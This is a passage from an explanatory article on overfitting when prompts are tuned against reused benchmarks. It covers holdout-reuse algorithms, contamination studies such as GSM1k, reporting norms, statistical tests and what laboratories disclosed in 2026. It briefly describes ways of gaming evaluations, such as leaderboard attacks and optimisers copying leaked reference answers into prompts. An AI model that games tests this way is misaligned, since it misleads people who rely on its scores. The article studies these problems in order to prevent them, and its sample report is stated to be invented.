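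Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data, with 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 for the holdout. The labels had no connection to the 10,000 variables, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. They kept variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined the best 500 into a classifier. Measured on an ordinary holdout, the classifier's accuracy was over 63%. With Thresholdout and a threshold of 4 points, the classifier didn't overfit the holdout, and the reported accuracy was correct to within about 4 points.

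The algorithm is a poor fit for small mathematics benchmarks. With 45 tuning problems and 30 hidden ones, a solver with 50% accuracy would get scores about 12 points apart by chance alone, so a threshold of 4 would soon use up the budget. For 20 prompts, an error of at most 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the formal guarantee requires about 1.1 million holdout problems. The algorithm still worked in Dwork and colleagues' experiment with much looser settings than the proof requires, but they had thousands of examples.

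### The Ladder

The Ladder is simpler and probably more useful for prompts. Blum and Hardt (2015) designed it for competition leaderboards, where people submit entries repeatedly. The algorithm compares each new score with the best one it has released. If the new score is higher by a clear margin, the algorithm releases it after rounding. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score.

This limits what a participant can learn from lucky scores. Blum and Hardt demonstrate the danger with an attack on a test of 4,000 yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. Each of the kept sets is slightly better than chance on the leaderboard's own labels, so the vote scores well above 50% there, but only 50% on other data. With an ordinary leaderboard, the false gain grows as the square root of the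 number of submissions. Under the Ladder, it grows only as the square root of that number's logarithm, because each new record is harder to beat by luck.

In one version, the margin is the standard error of the difference between the new entry and the previous best. If two prompts disagree on 6% of MATH-500, the margin is 1.1 points, and the new prompt must solve six more problems than the old one to get a score. If they disagree on seven problems of a 30-problem AIME, it must solve three more. Blum and Hardt liken this lenient rule to a significance test at the 0.15 level, and call the test a heuristic because it ignores the number of attempts.

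The program compares each prompt with the last released score, so several small improvements can add up to exceed the margin. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the rankings hardly changed.

The Ladder's proven guarantee is also loose, at about 39 points for 20 submissions on 500 problems, and it assumes that each participant has only one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A laboratory that starts a new Ladder on the same problems for each project has in effect opened several accounts.

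### Private tests and new problems

Both mechanisms assume that the tuner can't see the holdout answers, but anyone can see the answers to a published benchmark. The organisers of a private test keep the problems and answers secret, run each submitted prompt themselves and return only a total score. The contest on algebraic laws that Cázares entered worked partly this way. The organisers ran the prompts, but entrants could practise on public problems.

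Test problems are hard to keep private when another company runs the model, because the organisers have to send it the problems. Zhang and colleagues faced this in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of new school arithmetic problems that they did not publish. They thought it unlikely that companies would train on problems sent to their models, but as a precaution they held back a few finished problems and never used them in the test. They also promised to publish the whole set in June 2025, or earlier if three open models with different origins reached 95%. A fixed release date lets outsiders check the problems once they are no longer useful as a secret test.

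The alternative is to use problems that didn't exist during tuning. New competitions provide some for free every year. Epoch AI's current benchmark goes further by using 68 open Erdős problems, so nobody had a solution to leak or copy into a prompt when the benchmark came out. Each model gets only one attempt, so a prompt writer can't improve the scored result by trying again.

Even these problems go stale, because the solved ones would no longer be new to a model trained on the proofs published since the benchmark came out. The benchmark is also of little use for comparing prompts while scores are so close to zero. School problems are easy to score but expensive to write in large numbers, and research problems, though fresh, give very noisy scores.

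### What GSM1k found

GSM1k shows how much work it takes to copy a benchmark closely. Annotators working for Scale AI, a data company, wrote 2,108 problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem where the answers disagreed. After an audit and a final selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers, 1,205 problems remained. Paying the annotators cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 per remaining problem.

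GSM1k matched GSM8K well. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models still did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, by as much as 8 points. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 93.1% on GSM8K and 92.9% on GSM1k. Even the models with large drops could reason to some extent. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved half of the new problems.

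Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test with a prompt that had eight examples from outside GSM8K, instead of the standard five from GSM8K, and a different wording for the final answer. The table gives the drop from GSM8K to GSM1k, in percentage points, for some of the models whose results changed most and one whose results barely changed.

| Model | Standard prompt | Alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|
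| Llama 3 8B | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Phi-3 Mini (4k) | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| CodeLlama 34B Python | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B RL | −3.1 | 6.4 |

Across all 63 models, the average drop was 2.1 points with the standard prompt and 1.5 with the alternative. If a model's results differ between the two prompts on 30% of the problems, a 4-point change is only about twice its standard error, so a few of the 63 models will change that much by chance.

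DeepSeekMath's change is too large for that. It got 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76.0% with the alternative. The standard prompt probably led it to write answers that the scoring program couldn't read, so its score was already too low to drop much. The same model can therefore look overfitted or not depending on the prompt.

Contamination probably explains only part of the remaining drop. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8K's test problems, a likelihood that should be higher if the model saw them in training. It had a modest rank correlation of 0.36 with the drop. Two versions of Mixtral 8x22B had the lowest and the highest likelihoods but similar drops of 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops and a fairly low likelihood. The Llemma models had high likelihoods and almost no drop, although their developers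 had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on its test problems. They may collect training data that resembles the benchmark, or save several versions of a model during training and release the one with the best benchmark score. Choosing a version this way introduces the same kind of selection bias as picking the best of 20 prompts. The drop in scores on GSM1k combines all of these effects with any remaining difference between the two sets of problems.

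### Evidence that reuse does little harm

Researchers have reused famous test sets for years with less damage than the theory allows, so all this care may seem excessive. The best-known evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), the study that inspired GSM1k. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original instructions as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

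A drop like this has three possible parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the accuracy researchers gained by fitting their models to the old test images. The distribution gap comes from differences between the old and new images, such as the new ones being harder. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error is only about one percentage point, so it can't explain the drop in accuracy.

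Separating the other two parts requires scores from a series of models, not just one. Newer models tended to lose slightly less on the new images than older ones did, but they should have lost more if researchers had been fitting the old test set more and more closely. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while one of the newest models fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues also recovered almost exactly the original scores by using only the easiest new images. The difficulty of the new images therefore explains the drop much better than overfitting does.

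Roelofs and colleagues found the same in 120 Kaggle competitions, a result that *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls deeply surprising. Kaggle randomly divides each hidden test set into a public part, which supplies the leaderboard scores during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. In the competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores agreed closely. Even among the top entries, the gap due to overfitting was typically less than one percentage point.

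Moritz Hardt worked on the Kaggle study as well as on the Ladder and the reusable holdout. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) reported his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Reusing a test set is a mistake in theory because it removes the statistical guarantee, but the rankings it produced were mostly right. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) also discusses the criticism that overfitting and flaws in the data can misrepresent what models can do. Rankings can still be correct when these problems distort the scores.

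### Whether this carries over to prompts

Some of the reasons for these results apply to prompts. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows that reusing a test set does less harm when models make the same mistakes, because testing many similar models is less likely to turn up one that scores well by chance than testing many different ones. Two prompts for the same solver are often very similar in this sense, like the pair that disagreed on only 6% of MATH-500.

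Another reason, from Blum and Hardt, is that people who change course only when a new entry scores well above their previous best are unknowingly following the Ladder algorithm. Prompt writers could do this too, but popular optimisers don't. GEPA, for instance, accepts a new prompt that solves just one more problem than the old one, both in its small batches and in validation.

Test set size is a bigger obstacle. The four most popular accuracy competitions in the Kaggle study had between 3,171 and about 530,000 public test items. One of the few competitions in which public and private scores differed substantially had 90, still three times as many as a year's AIME. The reassuring results therefore come from much larger test sets than AIME provides.

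These reasons almost entirely cease to apply when the optimiser reads individual failures. Kaggle participants saw only a total score for each entry and had to infer everything else from it. This is slow even with yes-or-no labels, and the theory that *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites suggests that it is harder when each item has many possible answers. An AIME answer can be any of 1,000 integers, so scores alone would reveal very little about it. But if a failure report includes the reference answer, the optimiser can copy it into the prompt. When Mitra and Mahmud let their optimiser see the test items, it gained far more on them than it could without seeing them.

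ImageNet is a partial counterexample, because researchers could look at its images and labels and study their models' mistakes. But they usually responded by changing a network's design or training, which affects every image. Designing a network around one photograph is much harder than adding a problem-specific value such as 41/800 to a prompt.

A validation set of several hundred problems can therefore probably be reused a good deal if the optimiser sees only total scores, but it becomes a feedback set the first time the optimiser reads its failures. Where there is doubt, Recht and colleagues' method would also work for prompts. Researchers would score every prompt from a tuning run on new problems, in the order the optimiser wrote them. If the later prompts keep improving on the old problems but not on the new ones, the run has been overfitting. The ten prompts from DSPy's run could be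 tested this way.

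## Reporting how much tuning was done

Researchers can rerun every prompt from a tuning run only if someone saved them all. Papers usually print just the final prompt, and readers can rarely tell from its wording how much tuning came before it. Tom Silver demonstrated this in *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026) with two prompts for planning problems written in PDDL, a formal language for describing actions and goals.

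Silver kept changing the wording of a prompt until GPT-4.1 solved 80% of ten tasks, then changed it in the opposite direction until the model solved 30%. The prompt that scored 80% asks the model to narrate a story in which an agent's actions unfold one by one, and to list the actions at the end. The prompt that scored 30% tells the model that it is an AI planner, asks it to think step by step and gives a short example of the output format. Most people would probably expect the planner prompt to do better.

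Ten tasks are too few to show that the story prompt is better. If Silver had tried ten equally good prompts with independent results, the best and worst would differ by about 48 points on average, which is nearly the whole gap. The difference would be somewhat smaller if the prompts were tested on the same tasks. Silver doesn't report the number of prompts, but his argument doesn't depend on it, since no reader could tell from the wording how many he had tried.

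Silver uses "prompt fiddling" to mean changing a prompt to raise the score on a test set that is supposed to be held out. He does not object to tuning on other problems. He recommends that researchers tune on a validation set, report as much as possible about the tuning, and state what kind of new problems their results should apply to. He also favours benchmarks with truly hidden test sets and rules that treat fiddling as cheating. He urges extra care in reinforcement learning, where people often test on the tasks they trained on.

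Silver asks how anyone can write an informative and honest report of prompt tuning when the method was "I varied the words until it worked", and admits he has no answer. A partial answer is to have the test script save every prompt it runs, with the problems and the scores. The researcher can then state in the method section that they ran 23 versions on the same 45 problems and kept the highest-scoring one. The log won't include the reason for each edit, but readers need the number of versions more.

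### What a useful report contains

The number of prompts tried matters because luck adds more to the best score as more are tried. If any two prompts give different results on 20% of 45 validation problems, luck adds an average of 2.7 points to the best score after two tries and 11.8 points after 100. A 10-point gain is therefore probably mostly real after two tries but could easily be pure luck after 100.

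To judge a tuned prompt, a reader needs:

- the seed prompt, word for word, and its score on the same problems as the final prompt
- the number of prompts that anyone scored, including the failures
- the number of problems in each set, and who or what could read them
- the rule for choosing the winner, and whether it was fixed before the scores came in
- the budget, in attempts, money and hours of human work
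- the tuning that each baseline received
- validation and test scores for both the seed prompt and the final one

Small omissions can make these entries much less useful. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gives only partial credit to a paper that mentions "the test set" without its size, and full credit to one that specifies 500 problems from a named benchmark. The twelve papers it audited scored lowest on reporting cost.

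Few researchers report their tuning fully. Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, examined 286 papers from three leading conferences. About 70% printed their prompts word for word, but only 46.5% mentioned any refinement. In the rest, either nobody revised the prompts or nobody mentioned it. (Korn and colleagues used a prompt of their own to find relevant papers. They describe testing "various prompts" and keeping the one that missed the fewest.)

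Reviewers don't push very hard for more detail about tuning. Korn and colleagues analysed answers from 89 former committee members. Of these, 69% considered the exact prompt essential, but only 29% considered it essential to explain how the researchers refined it.

Incomplete reporting of tuning predates prompting. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) checked 50 language-processing papers from 2018 for details of how researchers had tuned their models' settings. Although 92% described their data splits, only 24% gave validation scores and 10% gave the number of settings tried.

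If a system wins with a smaller tuning budget than its competitor, giving it more tuning wouldn't reverse the result. If it wins with a larger budget, the cause could be the system, the tuning or both. Equal budgets don't guarantee a fair comparison, because people may already know how to get good results from the more familiar system.

### The best score to expect after n tries

Dodge and colleagues propose that researchers publish a curve of the best validation score to expect after n tries. The curve needs no extra runs because it reuses the scores from tuning. Sort the B scores from the lowest, x₁, to the highest, x_B. If we draw n of them at random, with replacement, the expected maximum is

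E(n) = Σ xᵢ × [ (i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ ]

The bracketed term is the probability that xᵢ is the highest score drawn. It equals the probability that all n draws fall among the lowest i scores, (i/B)ⁿ, minus the probability that they all fall among the lowest i − 1.

Suppose five prompts scored 50, 52, 54, 56 and 60. For two tries, the weights are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 out of 25, so the expected best score is (50 + 156 + 270 + 392 + 540)/25, or 56.3. The table also gives the expected best score when drawing without replacement, which is the average of the best scores from every group of n different prompts.

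| Tries | Expected best, with replacement | Expected best, without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| 2 | 56.3 | 56.8 |
| 3 | 57.4 | 58.2 |
| 4 | 58.0 | 59.2 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 60.0 |

A paper that reported only the best score, 60, would give a poor idea of what someone with time to try two prompts could expect. Even five random draws with replacement give an expected best score of only 58.5, because they miss the best prompt 33% of the time.

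In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), Tang, Lee and colleagues objected that the estimates with replacement are too low on average. Drawing without replacement removes this bias. Dodge's group replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) that the unbiased estimates vary more. When they compared two text classifiers using 15 to 30 scores for each, the unbiased method picked the worse classifier more often. They still recommend the original formula. Either formula seems fine as long as the report names it.

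A bigger problem is the small sample of five scores. There is a 24% chance that none of five random prompts comes from the best quarter of possible prompts, in which case the curve will level off too low. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) shows that curves from too little data can give contradictory results without warning, and it gives a way to draw exact confidence bands around them.

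The curves are especially useful for comparing methods, because which method is better can depend on how many tries each gets. In one of Dodge and colleagues' tests, a simple statistical classifier did better than a neural network when each got fewer than ten tries, and the neural network did better with more. The curves can also show that a paper left out information about tuning. Dodge and colleagues estimated that it would take 55 tries and 18 days of computing to expect the score reported for one published reading-comprehension model, although the paper had described no tuning.

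The formula assumes that the tries are independent random draws, but GEPA and people who revise prompts after reading failures base each new prompt on earlier ones. In that case, researchers could plot the best score so far after each new prompt, or run the whole optimiser several times and treat each run as one draw.

The other limitation is selection bias, which makes the curve rise even when all the prompts are equally good.

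### Scores over many wordings

One check that needs no tuning history is to have a language model paraphrase the final prompt and report the paraphrases' scores next to the original's, an idea Silver credits to Nishanth Kumar. Suppose a tuned prompt scores 60% on its validation problems and five paraphrases average 54%. The extra 6 points depend on the exact wording, either because it happened to suit those problems or because the solver performs better with it in general. If the gap disappears on new problems, it was probably luck.

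Paraphrasing can't detect leaked answers, though. A faithful paraphrase of DSPy's winning AIME prompt would still contain the value 41/800 and would probably do just as well on the problem that value comes from. Paraphrasing could also break a format rule that must be exact, which would make a good prompt look fragile.

Zahra Bashir, whom Silver also quotes, would use paraphrases earlier, when choosing the prompt. She would prefer prompts whose close variants also score well, and perhaps penalise those whose scores change a lot with small edits. With five paraphrases for each candidate, this takes six times as many runs. Using the extra runs to test more validation problems might help as much, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

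Which score to report depends on the purpose. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) recommend averaging over a large collection of prompts to measure a model's robustness, and comparing each model's best prompt when choosing a model to build a product on. Comparing best prompts is fair only if the models get equal tuning and are tested on fresh problems. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, who documented prompt hacking on a leaderboard, want benchmarks to also report the spread of scores across prompts.

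*AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to describe creatures from other planets, includes a short report of this kind. It compares five alternative wordings of its prompt. For each pair of wordings, it gives the average amount by which a model's score changed and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. Both figures are necessary because a wording that lowered every model's score by 10 points would leave the ranking unchanged.

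### Testing a gain on the same problems

When two prompts are tested on the same problems, the right statistical test compares their results problem by problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same approach for comparing two models.

Suppose the solver gets 26 of 60 test problems right with the seed prompt and 34 with the tuned prompt. If we treat the two scores as independent, the gain of 13.3 points has a standard error of 9.0, and a difference that large in either direction would arise by chance about 14% of the time.

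Suppose we also know that the tuned prompt fixed ten problems and broke two. If the prompts were equally good, those 12 changes would be like fair coin tosses. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of 12 tosses, 66 have exactly ten heads, 12 have eleven and one has twelve. The probability of at least ten fixes is therefore 79/4,096, or 1.9%. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives 3.9%.

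If more answers had changed, with 26 fixes and 18 breaks, the same totals would give a probability of about 29%. A report should therefore give both counts, or better, the result on every problem, so readers can run their own tests. The problems must also be held out from the tuning.

With repeated runs, the comparison uses each problem's average score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that pairing and averaging together can detect differences several times smaller in controlled experiments. Paraphrases of one question aren't independent, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions to estimate the error. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

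### Missing edits, secrecy and claims nobody can check

Keeping a log takes almost no effort, but extra runs can be expensive. Running five paraphrases of a prompt five times each on 60 AIME problems takes 1,500 attempts, which is affordable with a small model. On the Erdős benchmark, where each attempt can cost $300, running five paraphrases once each on all 68 problems could cost $102,000.

Even a careful log will miss some of the tuning. People try wordings in a chat window before they write a test script, and they bring habits from earlier projects on the same benchmark. Someone who borrows a published prompt also inherits its tuning, perhaps without knowing how much there was. It can also be unclear whether changing a comma counts as a new try. The simplest rule is to count every distinct text that received a score and to describe the rest in a sentence. Dodge and colleagues call manual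 search the least reproducible kind because different people make different decisions. Others can therefore use a log to check what happened, but not to repeat it.

A paper that reports testing 100 prompts can attract more suspicion than one that gives no number, although the second may have involved more tuning. Reviewers could correct this by treating a missing count as unknown rather than as zero.

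Companies have another reason not to report their tuning, because a good prompt may be commercially valuable. That could justify withholding the prompt, but a company can publish how many prompts it tried, its tuning budget and the data split it used without revealing the prompt.

Outsiders would still have to take those numbers on trust. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail" and wants it to cover companies' internal benchmarks too. One of his examples is OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, which reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without describing what the test contained or how anyone had checked it. His proposed audit trail documents the benchmark's errors, hidden requirements and leaks rather than the prompts, but the same norm would suit prompts too.

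If an outside organisation runs the final prompt once on secret problems, we don't need the tuning history to trust the score, though we would still need it to compare the score with a rival's. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a roughly similar arrangement, in which the Singapore AI Safety Institute and other partners test a small Gemini model on confidential benchmarks in a privacy-preserving environment.

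### What laboratories disclosed in 2026

The major laboratories disclose their settings fairly well but hardly anything about their prompt tuning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the standard configuration as maximum reasoning effort, default sampling settings and an average of five trials, and notes exceptions for individual benchmarks.

One exception is ArXivMath, a set of 49 research-level problems from recent paper abstracts. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools, averaged over four runs, and Anthropic warns that its training data may include some of the abstracts. The entry doesn't include the prompt or describe how Anthropic chose it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.73% according to the public leaderboard. With four runs of 49 problems, the difference is nine correct answers out of 196, or about two per run. This gap could easily be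 chance, and readers can't run a paired test without the results on each problem.

Anthropic describes one prompt experiment, on a coding benchmark called FrontierCode. Fable 5.1 was losing marks because it edited files outside the task. Telling it to be brief reduced those edits, but Anthropic reported the score without that instruction because it wanted to keep to the official evaluation. This is good practice, and the disclosure would be even more useful if it also gave the score with the instruction.

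Google's documents are shorter. Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3 Deep Think states that scores come from single attempts with default sampling settings, averaged over "multiple trials" on smaller benchmarks. It takes most scores for other companies' models from those companies' own reports. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash separates results Google computed from those it took from public leaderboards. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, it uses a score that the benchmark's organisers verified on a semi-private set.

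Meta is the most direct about unequal tuning. It says in its Muse Spark methodology that it tested rival models on agent tasks with the same framework as its own model, but that the tools and system prompts may not have been tuned for them. The rivals' scores may therefore be lower than their best. This warning is useful, but it doesn't include how much tuning Muse Spark received.

None of these statements includes the number of prompts that a company tried. Prompts can greatly affect comparisons when combined with other differences in setup. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables from four model launches in one week of September. On AutomationBench, a test of agents, Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. Marie attributes such gaps to differences in benchmark version, tools, budgets or scoring. He does not object to quoting a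 rival's published score, but he points out that a company may search extensively for good settings for its new model while using older numbers for rivals.

Independent testers can be more open because they have no model to promote. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes its prompt templates and sets the temperature to 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends another value. Using one template for every model makes selective tuning harder, but the template may suit some models better than others.

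### A sample report for an AIME prompt

The report below is invented, including the two models and all the numbers. It would fit on one page of an appendix, with the prompts and the results on each problem in separate files.

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Solver | Model M, with a fixed version, temperature 1, a limit of 32,000 output tokens and no tools |
| Seed prompt | "Solve the problem and give the final answer as an integer." |
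| Problems | AIME 2022–2024, shuffled: 45 for feedback and 45 for validation. AIME 2025 and 2026: 60 for the test |
| Prompts tried | 24, including the seed: 15 by one person and 8 by an optimiser. Both read failures on the feedback set only |
| Selection rule | Highest average over three validation runs, a rule we fixed before the first run |
| Budget | 1,080 feedback attempts, 3,240 validation attempts, $90 and 14 hours of human work |
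| Validation scores | Seed 41.5%, winner 56.3%, gain 14.8 points |
| Test scores, five runs | Seed 43.0%, winner 51.0%, gain 8.0 points (95% interval from paired differences: 1 to 15) |
| Estimated overfitting | 14.8 − 8.0 = 6.8 points |
| Gain by exam | 8.7 points on AIME 2025, 7.3 on AIME 2026 |
| Paraphrases | Five paraphrases of the winner, one test run each: average 49.3%, range 46.7% to 51.7% |
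| Baseline | Model N, with the same seed, number of prompts and budget: 49.0% on the test. The 2-point difference from Model M has a standard error of 4.6 |
| Use of the test set | We ran it only after choosing both models' prompts, and changed nothing afterwards |
| Known gaps | The prompt writer tried about ten wordings in a chat window before the log began, and had read the AIME 2025 solutions the year before |
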